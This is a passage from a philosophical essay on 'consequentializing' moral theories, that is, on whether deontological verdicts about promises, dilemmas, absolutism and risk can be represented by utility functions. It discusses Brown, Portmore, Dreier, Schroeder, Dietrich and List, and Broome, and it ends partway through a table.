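Campbell Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, worked out exactly which theories fit a single ranking. In his model, a person i chooses from a finite set A of possible worlds, each of which is the complete outcome of one act. Write Rᵢ(A) for the worlds in A that a theory permits i to choose. Brown calls a theory consequentialist if there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking of worlds such that Rᵢ(A) always consists of the highest-ranked worlds in A. He proves that a theory meets this definition if and only if it satisfies three conditions:

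- Agent neutrality: Rᵢ(A) = Rⱼ(A). Two people with the same options may do the same things.
- No moral dilemmas: Rᵢ(A) is never empty.
- Dominance: if i may choose x but not y from A, then i may not choose y from any other set that contains x.

A theory based on one ranking clearly satisfies all three conditions. To prove the converse, Brown ranks y at least as high as x if the theory permits y when x and y are the only options. He can compare any two worlds this way because there are no dilemmas. The ranking must also be transitive. Suppose it weren't, so that y ranks at least as high as x, and z at least as high as y, but z ranks below x. Now let someone choose from x, y and z. By dominance, the theory forbids z because x is available. It must then forbid y too, because if it permitted y while forbidding z, dominance would forbid z in a choice between only y and z, where the theory permits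 it. For the same reason, it must forbid x. So it permits nothing, which contradicts the second condition.

Abe's rule violates agent neutrality, at least if Abe and Bert could choose between the same possible worlds. Brown assumes they could, and concedes that agent neutrality would rule nothing out if they couldn't. He also considers letting the ranking vary from person to person, but objects that many rankings would then fit a theory equally well, so no single one would be *the* good. That is only a problem for someone trying to identify the good. A utility function doesn't have to be unique, and Dana's numbers weren't either.

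Even if each person has a separate function, the other two conditions exclude some theories. Satisficing theories, which permit any act that is good enough, violate dominance. Brown's example permits an act if it produces at least 80% as much wellbeing as every alternative. If the totals are 120, 100 and 80, the theory permits 120 and 100 but forbids 80, because 80% of 120 is 96. If we replace the 120 with 60, the theory permits both 100 and 80, because 80% of 100 is 80. To match both results, a single function would have to rank 100 both above 80 and equal to it, which is impossible.

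Brown's result also shows that a definitional circle needn't make a claim trivial. He defines "the good" as whatever we ought to maximise, yet "we ought to maximise the good" could still be false. If the correct moral theory violates his conditions, there is no single thing that we ought to maximise. Similarly, eighteenth-century chemists introduced "phlogiston" as a name for the substance that burning bodies release, but "burning bodies release phlogiston" was false because there was no such substance.

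### Optional sacrifices and incomparable values

You have one aspirin and a severe headache, and a stranger has a mild one. Most people would say that you may take the aspirin or give it away, even though giving it away leaves more pain overall. A single utility function can permit both acts only if it ranks them equally, but then it can't also represent giving the aspirin away as more generous.

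Ranking them equally causes another problem, as an example adapted from Brown shows. Dana can bring about one of three outcomes: she and the stranger both sleep well, only the stranger does, or only she does. Theodore Sider's self-other utilitarianism permits an act if it is best in total for everyone, or best in total for everyone except the agent.

- If Dana chooses between "both" and "only the stranger", she may do either, because the stranger sleeps well in both cases.
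- If she chooses between "only the stranger" and "only Dana", she may do either, because the total is the same.
- If she chooses between "both" and "only Dana", she must choose "both".

The first two verdicts require all three outcomes to have the same number, and the third requires "both" to have a higher number than "only Dana". No single function can meet both requirements, but two functions together can. One counts everyone's sleep and gives the outcomes 2, 1 and 1. The other leaves out Dana's sleep and gives them 1, 1 and 0. An act is permissible if at least one function ranks its outcome highest.

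This theory allows people to sacrifice themselves but not to favour themselves. Suppose you have two opioid tablets and need both to relieve your pain, while two strangers with similar pain need only one each. Giving the tablets away would relieve twice as much pain, but many people think you may keep them. Schefflerian utilitarianism allows this by counting your utility ten times in one of the rankings. If relieving one person's pain is worth 1, keeping the tablets scores 10 in that ranking and giving them away scores 2. In the ranking that leaves you out, the scores are 0 and 2. Neither option scores higher in both rankings, so you may do either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the theory simplistic because the choice of ten seems arbitrary.

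Using more than one function also helps if keeping a promise and relieving pain are sometimes incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. We can treat them like the choice between the army and the church. But the instruction is then no longer to maximise utility, and even a set of functions doesn't fit every theory. For example, it doesn't fit the choices of Sen's guest. If a function ranks one fruit highest among the two apples and the orange, it also ranks that fruit highest in any pair that includes it, so the guest would have to find it acceptable in each of those pairs. But she rejects every fruit in at least one pair.

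### When every option is wrong

Suikkanen's *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas* gives the example of David, who has promised to call his wife at exactly 5pm and, forgetting this, has promised to call a friend at the same time. If it is always wrong to break a promise, then David acts wrongly whether he calls his wife, his friend or neither. No utility function can produce this verdict, because at least one of the three outcomes must have the highest utility, and choosing it would then be permissible.

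Peterson replies that consequentialists can use a cyclic ranking, in which the first option outranks the second, the second outranks the third, and the third outranks the first. Every option is then wrong because another outranks it. This might rescue consequentialism, if a consequentialist may rank outcomes in a circle, but a utility function can't represent such a ranking, because numbers can't be ordered in a circle. The reply is also odd in David's case, because any cycle of his three options ranks calling nobody above one of the two calls.

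Dreier's simpler reply is that he claims only that we can consequentialize every *plausible* theory, and he thinks theories with dilemmas aren't plausible. Brown doesn't believe in dilemmas either, but he regards their impossibility as a substantive claim, so a view that implies it has some content. Dreier's reply may also exclude more than he would like. *Deontic Cycling and the Structure of Commonsense Morality* (2012) argues that almost anything we would recognise as commonsense morality gives us, in some cases, stronger reason to do B than A, C than B, and A than C. If that's right, anyone who dismisses every theory that doesn't fit a ranking must dismiss commonsense morality too.

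Another way to allow for dilemmas is to say that David's two calls are incomparable, and that an act is permissible only if it is at least as good as every alternative. Neither call passes this test, so both are wrong. Suikkanen objects that the test also produces dilemmas where there are none. Suppose you promise to meet a friend at a café, and a demon then threatens to put her through 20 years of agony if you go. If keeping promises and preventing harm are incomparable, both going and staying away are wrong, but obviously you should stay away. We could insist that the two values are incomparable only in cases that already seem like dilemmas, but then we would have little reason to believe this apart from those cases.

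Brown thinks the test itself is too strict. If a friend promises to show you one of the most impressive sights in Britain and takes you to Salisbury Cathedral, you can't complain that you should have seen Stonehenge instead, unless Stonehenge is *more* impressive. By this standard, an act is permissible if no available act is better, so David may make either call.

### The absolutist and continuity

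All these cases assume that people know how their acts will turn out. When people don't know, we need an expectational function, and some moral theories don't have one.

Consider Ruth, who believes that no benefit can justify breaking a promise. She is on her way to meet a friend when she comes across the stranger, and there are three possible outcomes:

- B: she keeps the promise and the stranger gets help.
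- K: she keeps the promise and the stranger gets no help.
- H: she breaks the promise and the stranger gets help.

Ruth ranks B above K and K above H. She could stop for a few minutes and would probably still arrive on time. Stopping is a gamble that yields B if she arrives on time, which has probability p, and H otherwise. She refuses the gamble unless p is exactly 1.

Let B have a utility of 1 and H a utility of 0, and let k be the utility of K. Since K ranks strictly between the others, k must be more than 0 and less than 1. The expected utility of stopping is

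p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

so Ruth should stop whenever p is greater than k. If k is 0.999, for example, she should stop when p is 0.9995, but she refuses. Moving k closer to 1 doesn't help, because there is always a probability between k and 1. Setting k equal to 1 would make her indifferent between K and B, and she isn't, because she would like the stranger to get help. So no real number works for K.

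Ruth violates the continuity axiom, because she considers the gamble worse than K for any p below 1 and better than K when p = 1. Peterson thinks that Kant and Robert Nozick would reject the axiom for similar reasons, since Nozick held that imposing even a slight risk of violating someone's rights is itself a violation of those rights.

A person can be an absolutist about certain outcomes without agreeing with Ruth about risk. Some people think killing an innocent person is worse than giving any number of people mild headaches. Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, explains that if every headache adds the same disutility, expected utility theorists can represent this view only by giving the death infinite disutility. But suppose the first headache adds 0.5, the second 0.25, the third 0.125 and so on, so that the total never reaches 1, and a death has a disutility of 2.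 Then no number of headaches is as bad as a death, although three headaches (0.875) are worse than a 40% chance of a death (0.8). This function satisfies continuity, but it implies that the hundredth person's headache hardly matters, which seems unfair to that person. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) also argues that absolutists can answer objections about risk with orthodox expected utility theory.

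### Infinite and lexical values

Ruth could assign H a utility of minus infinity. Any gamble with some chance of H would then have an expected utility of minus infinity, and she would refuse it, as she wants to. But this makes all such gambles equally bad. Martin Smith gives the example of a doctor with three drugs that would each cure a fatal disease but have probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001 of killing the patient. If a death has infinite disutility, the three drugs have the same expected utility and the doctor may prescribe any of them. Likewise, if Ruth can't rule out being late, trying to arrive on time has the same expected utility as not turning up.

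A better solution is to give up the idea that a utility is a single number. Peterson cites a 1954 result by Hausner, who dropped continuity, strengthened independence, and proved that we can still represent preferences with lists of numbers. For Ruth, the first number could be minus the expected number of broken promises, and the second the help she expects to give:

| Option | Broken promises (as a negative) | Help |
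|---|---|---|
| B for certain | 0 | 1 |
| K for certain | 0 | 0 |
| Stop, with a 99% chance of arriving on time | −0.01 | 1 |
| Stop, with a 1% chance of arriving on time | −0.99 | 1 |
| H for certain | −1 | 1 |

Ruth compares the first numbers, and looks at the second numbers only if the first are equal. This is a lexical ordering, like the order of words in a dictionary. She still ranks K above every gamble, but now she also ranks a 1% risk of being late above a 99% risk. By the same method, the doctor should prescribe the safest drug.

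Ruth may never get as far as the second number, because almost everything she does slightly changes her chance of breaking some promise. She would have to let the stranger suffer to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of being late. Martin Smith builds on a proposal by Chad Lee-Stronach to let people ignore sufficiently small risks. If "small" means improbable, we could make a large risk disappear by dividing it up, since a 1% chance of being late consists of thousands of much less likely ways of being late. Smith would instead define a negligible risk by how abnormal the outcome would be. Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* distinguishes several types of theory with moral constraints and defends them with formal results about what is possible for each type.

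### Deontological decision theory

Deontologists, who think that some acts are wrong even when they have the best consequences, have a practical reason to be interested in consequentializing, because they need to know what to do when they aren't sure whether an act will break a promise or harm someone. Seth Lazar, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls his interest in it "purely instrumental". He starts with his theory's verdicts about cases where people know the outcomes, restates them as a ranking, and uses decision theory to extend them to uncertain cases. He argues in *Duty and Doubt* that the central principles of simple decision theory shouldn't put deontologists off. Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010) accept that a restated theory can preserve the original verdicts while hiding or misrepresenting the reasons for them.

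However, the verdicts about known outcomes aren't enough to determine the utilities. Suppose a theory requires Dana to keep her promise if she could only spare the stranger an hour of pain, but to break it if she could spare the stranger the whole night. On the scale where N is 0, L is 0.5 and H is 1, K could be 0.6 or 0.9. If Dana has an 80% chance of sparing the stranger the night, and otherwise achieves nothing, she should try if K is 0.6 and go to meet her friend if K is 0.9. To choose between these numbers, a deontologist has to judge how serious it is to break a promise, which is another moral judgement.

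Peterson would get the numbers from uncertainty about what is right. If you are fairly certain that you promised a librarian to return a book today, the probability that returning it is your duty might be 0.99. He bases a scale on such probabilities, using a 1959 theorem of Luce's. But the probabilities seem to measure how sure we are, not how much is at stake. You may be just as sure that you shouldn't burn the library down, though that would be much worse than failing to return the book.

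Optional acts cause difficulties here too, because decision theory normally requires people to choose the best option. Lazar concludes that deontologists must change the decision rule as well as the values. *Deontological decision theory and lesser-evil options* adds cases in which a person may, but doesn't have to, do something that would usually be wrong to prevent a greater evil, and argues that these cases call for a more innovative approach to risk.

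### How much the claim excludes

The more we require of the function, the more moral theories the claim "morality is a utility function" rules out. In the table, the requirements get stricter from the first row to the fourth, and each of these rows excludes every theory that the rows above it exclude. The last row adds a requirement about risk to the second row's requirements.

| Requirement | What it excludes |
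|---|---|
| Some function for each choice | Theories on which every option is sometimes wrong |
| One function for each person at each moment | Theories on which a third option can change the verdict on two others, such as satisficing |
| One function for each person's whole life | Rules against breaking a promise now to keep more later, unless earlier promises count for more |
| One function for everybody | Abe's rule, and special duties to one's own family |
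| One real-valued expectational function for each person at each moment | Ruth's refusal to risk breaking a promise for any benefit |

The second row assumes that the description of an outcome doesn't include which other options were available. If it does, a utility function can again express satisficing theories and the choices of Sen's guest, and the second row excludes little more than the first.

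People who want to use a utility function to make decisions under uncertainty need the condition in the last row, so their claim does have content. They have to reject Ruth's view, and they can't believe that David does wrong whichever call he makes. But these conditions limit only the form of a moral theory, so someone who ranked outcomes as better the more pain strangers suffer would satisfy every row.

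## Whether the ranking explains the verdicts or the reverse

Suppose a utility function gives the right verdict in every case. Abe's function, for example, ranks keeping his promise above breaking it, even though Bert and Carl will break theirs if he keeps his, and we agree that Abe should keep it. Is breaking the promise wrong because its outcome ranks lower, or does its outcome rank lower because breaking the promise is wrong? The function assigns the same numbers either way. But if the outcome ranks lower because breaking the promise is wrong, the ranking can't explain why it is wrong.

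### Badness and wrongness

The British philosophers E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross raised this problem in 1928 and 1939. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both argued that even if broken promises are bad, we should think so only because it is wrong to break a promise. Suppose Abe promises to meet a friend, but a flood stops him. She wastes her afternoon, just as she would if he had broken his promise, but the outcome seems less bad. Carritt and Ross could say that this is because Abe has done nothing wrong. A consequentialist could answer that it is because the outcome doesn't include a deliberate breach, which we can describe without calling it wrong. The consequentialist would still have to explain why a deliberate breach is worse than a flood that has the same effects.

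Robert Nozick complained in 1974 that such theories are gimmicks. To consequentialize a rival theory, one takes whatever makes acts wrong according to that theory and relabels it as something that makes outcomes rank low. How much this matters depends on what the ranking is for. Lazar can admit that his ranking is a gimmick because his interest in it is practical, but someone who thinks the ranking explains why acts are wrong can't admit this.

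### Two names for one theory?

Dreier thinks there is nothing left to explain, because a theory and its consequentialized version are "notational variants", like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius and at 212 degrees Fahrenheit, and people who use different scales aren't disagreeing about water. Similarly, John Rawls held that equality can help make an act right without making its outcome good. Someone else might say that equality makes the outcome good, and so helps make the act right. Dreier thinks the two would soon realise that they differ only in how they use the word "good".

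This is plausible for equality, but Dreier needs it to hold for everything that makes acts right. Following Foot, he argues that our ordinary idea of a good outcome has too little content of its own to separate from the idea of what we should choose. If so, "this act has the best outcome" and "this is the act to choose" amount to the same claim.

S. Andrew Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, replies that goodness may be only one of the things that make an option worth choosing. His example is a theory Nozick once considered, which tells us to maximise the happiness of all living beings but never to sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and we can trade one being's happiness against another's. The ban on sacrifice only divides acts into the permitted and the forbidden. Someone who holds this theory therefore has a reason to call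 happiness "good" and the ban something else.

Schroeder also describes acts that are better but wrong, such as a doctor secretly vaccinating children against their parents' wishes. Many deontologists would say this is wrong even though it has a better result than leaving the children unvaccinated. A single ranking that matches their verdicts has to put it below every permissible alternative, perhaps next to giving slightly too little to charity. But the two acts seem to be wrong in different ways, and may call for different attitudes to punishment and forgiveness. We could recover the difference from the separate rankings of results and constraints, but the combined ranking has lost this part of the original theory.

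In an example from Frank Jackson, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses against Dreier, people agree about the ranking but disagree about the verdict. Wonderful things will happen if you raise both arms, dreadful things if you raise only the left, and nothing much otherwise. You are free to raise both, but in fact, if you raise your left arm, you won't raise the right. Some philosophers say you shouldn't raise your left arm, because the result would be dreadful. Others say you should, because you should raise both. They rank all the outcomes the same way, so "has the best outcome" doesn't seem to mean the same as "ought to be done".

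Economists have had a similar dispute. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer hold that two economic theories are equivalent if they have the same implications for choice. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2012) object that a theory can be about more than the evidence for it. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, verdicts could be our evidence about what makes acts right. Dreier could reply that ancient people existed, whereas there may be no moral facts beyond the verdicts. Schroeder suspects that Dreier may have something like this in mind, but points out that it would need a long argument of its own.

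### Kantianizing utilitarianism

On one reading of Kant, an act is right because it shows proper respect for humanity. If we add the assumption that an act shows proper respect if and only if it maximises happiness, we have "Kantianized" utilitarianism, because this Kantian theory gives all the utilitarian verdicts. We could also say that an act is right because God wills it, and that God wills us to maximise happiness. In general, if acts are right on one theory because they have feature F, and on another because they have feature G, we can make the first theory give the same verdicts as the second by assuming that acts have F exactly when they have G.

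A perfect match between a utility function and the correct verdicts can't show that acts are right because of their utility. If it could, a perfect match with the Kantianized theory would equally show that they are right because they respect humanity. Dreier can accept this, since he thinks we can equally well restate every plausible theory as a form of deontology. It is more awkward for someone who claims that morality is *really* a utility function.

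We can still tell such theories apart by asking what their supporters would say if they changed their minds about something. If the believer became convinced that God wills us to torture children for fun, she would have to concede that doing so was right. A utilitarian wouldn't, because her view about what is right doesn't depend on what God wills. So the theories differ in what they take to explain the verdicts, though this doesn't show which of them is true.

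Consequentialists often say their theory has a special attraction because it always allows us to bring about the best outcome. Sachs (2010) argues in *Consequentialism's Double-Edged Sword* that if consequentialists can build a ranking that fits a rival theory's verdicts, the rival most likely gains this attraction too. A Kantian can use the same ranking and agree that we may always bring about the top-ranked outcome. To keep the attraction to themselves, consequentialists have to add that an act is permissible *because* of where its outcome ranks.

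### Starting from what people should prefer

Douglas Portmore, a leading defender of consequentializing, does think that the ranking explains the verdicts. He thinks that whenever we act intentionally, we are trying to make the world go a certain way, even if we only want to make it one in which we go for a run. If so, our reasons to act would naturally come from our reasons to prefer some outcomes to others. On this view, Abe shouldn't break his promise because he ought to prefer the outcome in which he keeps it. Portmore thinks that Carritt and Ross were wrong to explain the preference by the duty.

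He thinks we have separate judgements about what people ought to prefer, so he doesn't derive the ranking from the verdicts. Suppose Sergio can rescue only one of two groups of drowning people, and the slightly smaller group includes your child. You might think that Sergio ought to save the larger group but that you ought to prefer that he save the smaller one. So a judgement about what you should prefer needn't follow from a judgement about what the person acting should do.

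Judgements about acts and judgements about outcomes can conflict when you are the one acting. Suppose that, according to a moral theory, a father should turn his daughter in to the police, but it seems to us that he ought to prefer the outcome in which he doesn't. Portmore keeps the principle that one act is morally better than another exactly when its outcome ranks higher, so he has to give up one of the two judgements. He adjusts the verdicts and the ranking until they fit with each other and with everything else we believe. The resulting theory may therefore reject some of the verdicts it was meant to capture, whereas a ranking copied from those verdicts would preserve them all.

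Portmore also needs a reason for Abe to prefer keeping his own promise even when that means letting two other people break theirs. He says people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, which critics of consequentialism such as Bernard Williams also believe. This is a much better answer than "otherwise we'd get the wrong verdict". But part of the case for it is that Abe should blame himself more for breaking his own promise than for letting two others break theirs. If people deserve blame only for doing wrong, the verdict is already part of the reason for the preference. Portmore has to explain special responsibility without relying on wrongness, perhaps by saying that Abe's acts are his own doing in a way that Bert's aren't.

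Schroeder points out that Portmore and Dreier can't both be right, though people often treat them as allies. If "good" just means "worth choosing", then "we may always choose the best outcome" is true by definition, so it can't make some theories more attractive than others. Nor can a consequentialized theory be more attractive than the original if they are the same theory. Schroeder adds that even if Portmore wins this dispute, someone who thinks acts are right because people could agree to them may find that idea more attractive than Portmore's. It's hard to see how either could persuade the other.

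### The victim or the killer's clean hands

Suppose the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth, and that killing the sixth would be wrong. Stephen Emet and Christopher Howard argue that theories like Portmore's give the wrong reason for this. The natural reason is that the sixth person isn't a mere means for saving others. Howard says that if the wrongness comes from what you should prefer, we have to appeal instead to a self-indulgent preference for keeping your own hands clean.

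The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that an explanation can have several steps. You owe the sixth person respect because she has a certain kind of value. You ought to prefer the outcome in which you don't use her because you owe her that respect, and killing her is wrong because you ought to prefer that outcome. So the victim can be the ultimate source of the prohibition even if your preference is one of the steps in explaining it.

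Howard's argument needs more than the fact that your reasons come from the victim's value, because they could come from it through a preference. But this reply shows only that such a route is possible. If you already owe the victim respect, and killing her would fail to respect her, that seems enough to make it wrong, and it is unclear what the preference adds. Portmore could say that every reason to act has to pass through a preference because acting is a way of making the world go as one wants. His answer would then depend mostly on that general view about action.

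Frances Kamm's theory, which Schroeder mentions, is even harder to restate. She thinks it is wrong to kill one person to save several because people are inviolable, meaning that others may not treat them in certain ways. A murderer violates his victim but doesn't make her less inviolable. We can rank violations low, but that isn't the same as valuing a status that nobody's acts can change.

### Is acting just producing outcomes?

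Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, grants that acting might be just producing outcomes, but argues that people who consequentialize can't consistently believe this. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and you can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Pushing him leads to one death instead of five, so a consequentialist who thinks it's wrong has to find something bad in the killing itself. But Muñoz argues that consequentialism was attractive only because of the view that acting is just producing outcomes, and on that view, if two acts have the same effects, neither can be worse.

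An obvious objection is that the acts do have different outcomes, because one produces a killing and the other produces a letting-die. Muñoz replies that this assumes there is already a difference between killing and letting die, and the consequentialist was supposed to tell us what it is. Someone might look for it in physical details, since you have to move your arms to push the man. So Muñoz imagines a villain who can make people vanish without lifting a finger:

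- Five people are about to vanish. The villain saves them by making a sixth person vanish.
- Six people are about to vanish. The villain can save either five of them or the sixth, and he saves the five.

The effects are the same, but in the first case the sixth person was in no danger until the villain acted. Muñoz thinks that if this matters, an act can be a response to a situation as well as a way of producing results. Keeping a promise is a response to having made it, much as resentment is a response to an offence. If a despot offers you a fortune to resent a friend for giving you a lovely present, that doesn't make it fitting to resent her, however much good you could do with the money.

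Portmore could reply that the sixth person's earlier safety matters because it affects which outcome the villain ought to prefer. That reply is consistent, and Muñoz doesn't claim to show that consequentialism is false. But once the past can make this difference, Portmore can no longer say that only outcomes are the right *kind* of thing to be a reason. He loses one argument for explaining acts by preferences, though he could still find another.

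### Paying for coffee

In *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, Hurley doubts that a ranking can even match the verdicts of Kant and Aristotle. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a vicious gangster who pays for his coffee, but not for a just person's reasons. On Hurley's reading, Kant and Aristotle give two verdicts, that the gangster does the right thing and that he doesn't act rightly, or as duty requires.

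If the outcomes we rank include only whether he pays, the ranking doesn't produce the second verdict. If we also include his reasons and rank paying for the right reasons highest, the verdicts match. But Hurley argues that we have then only listed the acts the Kantian already approved of and redescribed them as things that happen. Either way, we don't get a consequentialist version of Kant's theory.

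One objection is that the second verdict is about the gangster's character, not his action. Hurley answers with a comparison to belief. If you believe something true for bad reasons, you don't know it, and that is a criticism of your belief as well as of you. Similarly, the gangster's reasons affect how he pays. He might steal the money for the coffee, or walk out without paying if he noticed that the security camera was broken. This is a reasonable answer, but a consequentialist can still refuse to count "acting rightly" as a verdict about what to do.

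Hurley's more general point doesn't depend on the gangster. Doing something always brings it about that one does it, so on any moral theory, Dana trivially brings it about that she keeps her promise by keeping it. It doesn't follow that she keeps it for the sake of that result. Portmore's view requires that the value of the outcome give Dana her reason, and including her act in the ranked outcome doesn't show that it does.

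### Recording what matters

A different way to represent a moral theory is to write down its reasons as well as its ranking. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, do this in two parts. The first part lists which properties of the options matter in a given situation. The second says which sets of properties outweigh which others. Write N(x, C) for the properties of option x that matter in situation C, and ⊵ for "at least weakly outweighs". Then x is permissible in C if and only if

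N(x, C) ⊵ N(y, C) for every available option y.

A property can depend on what else is available, so this method can represent Sen's polite guest. Taking an apple is greedy if the only other apple is smaller, but not if the other apple is larger.

Dietrich and List also use it to show how two theories can give the same verdicts for different reasons. One version of egoism tells Dana to consider Dana's welfare and Ben to consider Ben's, so different properties matter for different people. Another tells everyone to consider the chooser's own welfare, so the same properties matter for everyone. Because both versions recommend the same choices, you could not tell from someone's choices which one they held.

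We can construct a moral example from Dana's four outcomes. What matters on the friend theory is whether Dana denies her friend what she promised her, and on the record theory, whether she makes herself a promise-breaker. The stranger's relief from pain also matters on both theories.

| Outcome | What matters on the friend theory | What matters on the record theory | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | Friend denied her due; a night's relief | Dana a promise-breaker; a night's relief | 1 |
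| K | None of these | None of these | 0.8 |
| L | Friend denied her due; an hour's relief | Dana a promise-breaker; an hour's relief | 0.5 |
| N | Friend denied her due | Dana a promise-breaker | 0 |

Suppose both theories weigh their properties in the order shown and give the same answers about gambles. Dana denies her friend her due, in this sense, if and only if she becomes a promise-breaker. So the theories agree about every choice she could make, and one utility function, with the same 0.3 difference between K and L, fits both. But they disagree about why L is worse than K. The friend theory gives the friend a complaint and explains why Dana should apologise to her. On the record theory, the friend is almost incidental, and Dana is keeping her own hands clean, as Howard feared.

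The function can also lose information that affects what Dana should do next. A third theory, on which it matters whether someone is left waiting, also fits all four outcomes, because the friend is waiting for Dana. But suppose the friend has forgotten about the meeting. Dana would still break a promise by not turning up, though nobody would be waiting. She couldn't tell from the four numbers whether that would be as bad as before, but she could from a list of what matters.

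Dietrich and List admit that their method can become as empty as the recipe. If we allow properties like "being option x in situation C", we can represent any set of verdicts by letting the property of each permitted option outweigh the others. So we have to decide first which properties could plausibly matter, and we can't infer them from the verdicts.

### What is left of the definitional circle

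The circle was to define the right act as the one that maximises a function, and the function as the one that ranks right acts highest. The circle remains if someone copies Abe's verdicts into a ranking and then says that breaking his promise is wrong because it ranks low. Dietrich and List's method doesn't remove it if "is wrong" is one of the properties that matter. Dreier can keep both definitions because he treats them as two ways of saying the same thing, but he then needs another way to find out which acts are right.

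Portmore avoids the circle if we can judge what people ought to prefer without first judging what they ought to do. That seems possible in Sergio's case but less clear in Abe's. We can still revise each kind of judgement in light of the other without bringing back the definitional circle, because such revision concerns how we support a theory, not what makes acts right.

Carritt and Ross also avoid the circularity, by letting wrongness explain the ranking. We can also avoid it without choosing between them and Portmore. The fact that Dana would be breaking a promise to her friend might explain both why it would be wrong to stay with the stranger for an hour and why L gets a lower number than K, so neither the wrongness nor the number would have to explain the other.

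## Using utility to measure what is better

If the promise itself explains why Dana should keep it, her utility function doesn't have to. Someone can then deny the third premise of the circularity argument, that people offer the function to explain or justify her preferences, and use the function only as a measure. This use isn't circular, just as it isn't circular to use a kitchen scale to find out which bag of flour is heavier when the scale doesn't explain why. But if the function measures only what Dana prefers, we can't learn from it whether she should keep her promise.

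### From preference to betterness

Broome applies the mathematics of utility theory to betterness instead of preference, replacing "the person prefers A to B" with "A is better than B". The theorems still hold if betterness satisfies the axioms, because the proofs don't depend on the relation between A and B being preference. Broome (1991) explains in *Weighing Goods* that this interpretation is also more general, since it leaves open whether a person's preferences determine what is good for her.

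Under this reading, A ≿ B means that A is at least as good as B. To find K's number, we ask Dana what chance of sparing the stranger a painful night would be exactly as good as keeping her promise. Her answer of 80% can now be mistaken. Ben gives K the same number as N, so he and Dana now disagree about what is better, rather than just having different tastes, and at most one of them is right.

People's preferences can differ from what is better even if nobody has reasoned badly. In Broome's example, a river will soon flood one side of a valley. The government could tax the farmers to build defences, which would leave everyone modestly prosperous. Otherwise half the farmers will be ruined and the rest will grow rich. Each farmer optimistically expects the river to flood the other side, so they all prefer to have no defences. No evidence shows that any of them is wrong about the odds. But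 building is better, at least if ruin is bad enough, and not building can't be better for every farmer, because if the river is likely to flood the right side, the farmers there need the defences.

Broome is still inclined to think that the government shouldn't build, because everyone is against it. If he is right, even a perfect measure of betterness doesn't settle what anyone ought to do. We would also need the principle that people ought to do whatever is best, which many deontologists reject.

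The measure doesn't explain why one outcome is better than another, either. In Broome's phrase, value "merely represents betterness". The explanation comes from particular facts, such as the stranger's pain and the friend's wasted afternoon. These can include moral facts. The first chapter of *Weighing Goods* allows the wrongness of breaking a promise to count as a bad feature of the outcome. A function that measures betterness would then have moral content and couldn't explain why breaking promises is wrong, but nobody would be using it for that.

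### Does betterness obey the axioms?

Broome thinks that betterness satisfies the axioms "fairly well, though not perfectly", and probably better than people's actual preferences do. Broome (1993) argues in *Goodness is reducible to betterness* that transitivity comes from the logic of comparatives.

The other axioms need a different defence. We could try to show that rational preferences satisfy them, and then identify betterness with what some rational person would prefer. Broome (1991) follows this route in *The Coherence of Good* and concludes that it can't completely succeed. The farmers illustrate one difficulty, since their preferences may all be rational even though the two sides of the valley disagree about the odds.

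Independence has some plausibility of its own. Suppose that Dana chooses between two options and then tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the stranger gets an hour's relief whichever option she chose, so the options differ only in what happens on heads. It seems that only this difference can make one of them better, because heads and tails never happen together, so what the stranger gets on tails can't add to or spoil what he gets on heads. Other goods do interact, and Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds this kind of separability plausible for chance events but not for the ingredients of a life, such as health, education and the size of one's house.

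The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that fairness is an exception to independence. Suppose Dana has one dose of painkiller, and two strangers are in equal pain. Giving it to either stranger is equally good, so independence implies that tossing a coin is exactly as good as giving the dose to the first. Many people think the coin is better because it gives both strangers a chance. We could reply that "the first stranger wins a fair toss" and "Dana picks the first stranger" are different outcomes. This saves the axiom in the same way that counting cowardice as part of staying at home saved Maurice's preferences. It also has the same drawback, because somebody must first judge that fairness matters.

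### A verdict that nobody supplied

Suppose Dana learns that staying with the stranger would certainly spare him a painful hour and has an even chance of sparing him the whole night. This is an even chance of H or L, which she has never compared with keeping her promise (K). Its utility is 0.75, below K's 0.8, so keeping the promise is better.

This isn't a repetition of anything she said. Her judgements about K and L concern different gambles, and they don't yield the new verdict without the axioms. She might even find the verdict surprising. With some relief guaranteed, staying may seem better to her than leaving. She can't simply add that opinion to her others, because the gamble's utility is

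0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × u(L),

which is above 0.8 only if L is above 0.6. If L stays at 0.5, the gamble is better only if K is below 0.75. So Dana has to decide that an hour's relief matters more than she thought, or that the promise matters less, or else reject one of the axioms. If she had only been recording her opinions, a new one could never have forced her to give up an old one.

She also has a partial answer to the charge that she justifies her judgements in a circle. If a friend asks why keeping the promise is better than staying for this gamble, she can give an argument that doesn't use that claim as a premise. The friend can accept the argument without already sharing her view of the gamble, as long as he shares her views about K and L.

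But she can't use K's number to defend the judgement about K, because the number came from that judgement. The function helps people who share some moral judgements work out others, but it gives someone like Ben, who rejects the premise about K, no reason to accept the results.

### Arrow's objection

Dana's inference uses only the order of the gambles. The theorem guarantees that some set of numbers will give the right order when we take averages, but it doesn't show that those numbers are amounts of good. So although L is halfway between N and H, it doesn't follow that an hour's relief does half as much good as a night's. Arrow's remark that we could square the whole scale is an objection to drawing that conclusion.

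There are at least two explanations of why a certain hour of relief is as good as an even chance of a whole night. The first hour may do half as much good as the whole night, perhaps because it lets the stranger fall asleep. Or it may do only a quarter as much good, but be just as good as the gamble because it is bad to leave someone's relief to chance. On the second explanation, the amounts of good could be the squares of Dana's utilities:

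| Outcome | Utility | Amount of good if risk doesn't matter | Amount of good if it is the square of utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1 | 1 | 1 |
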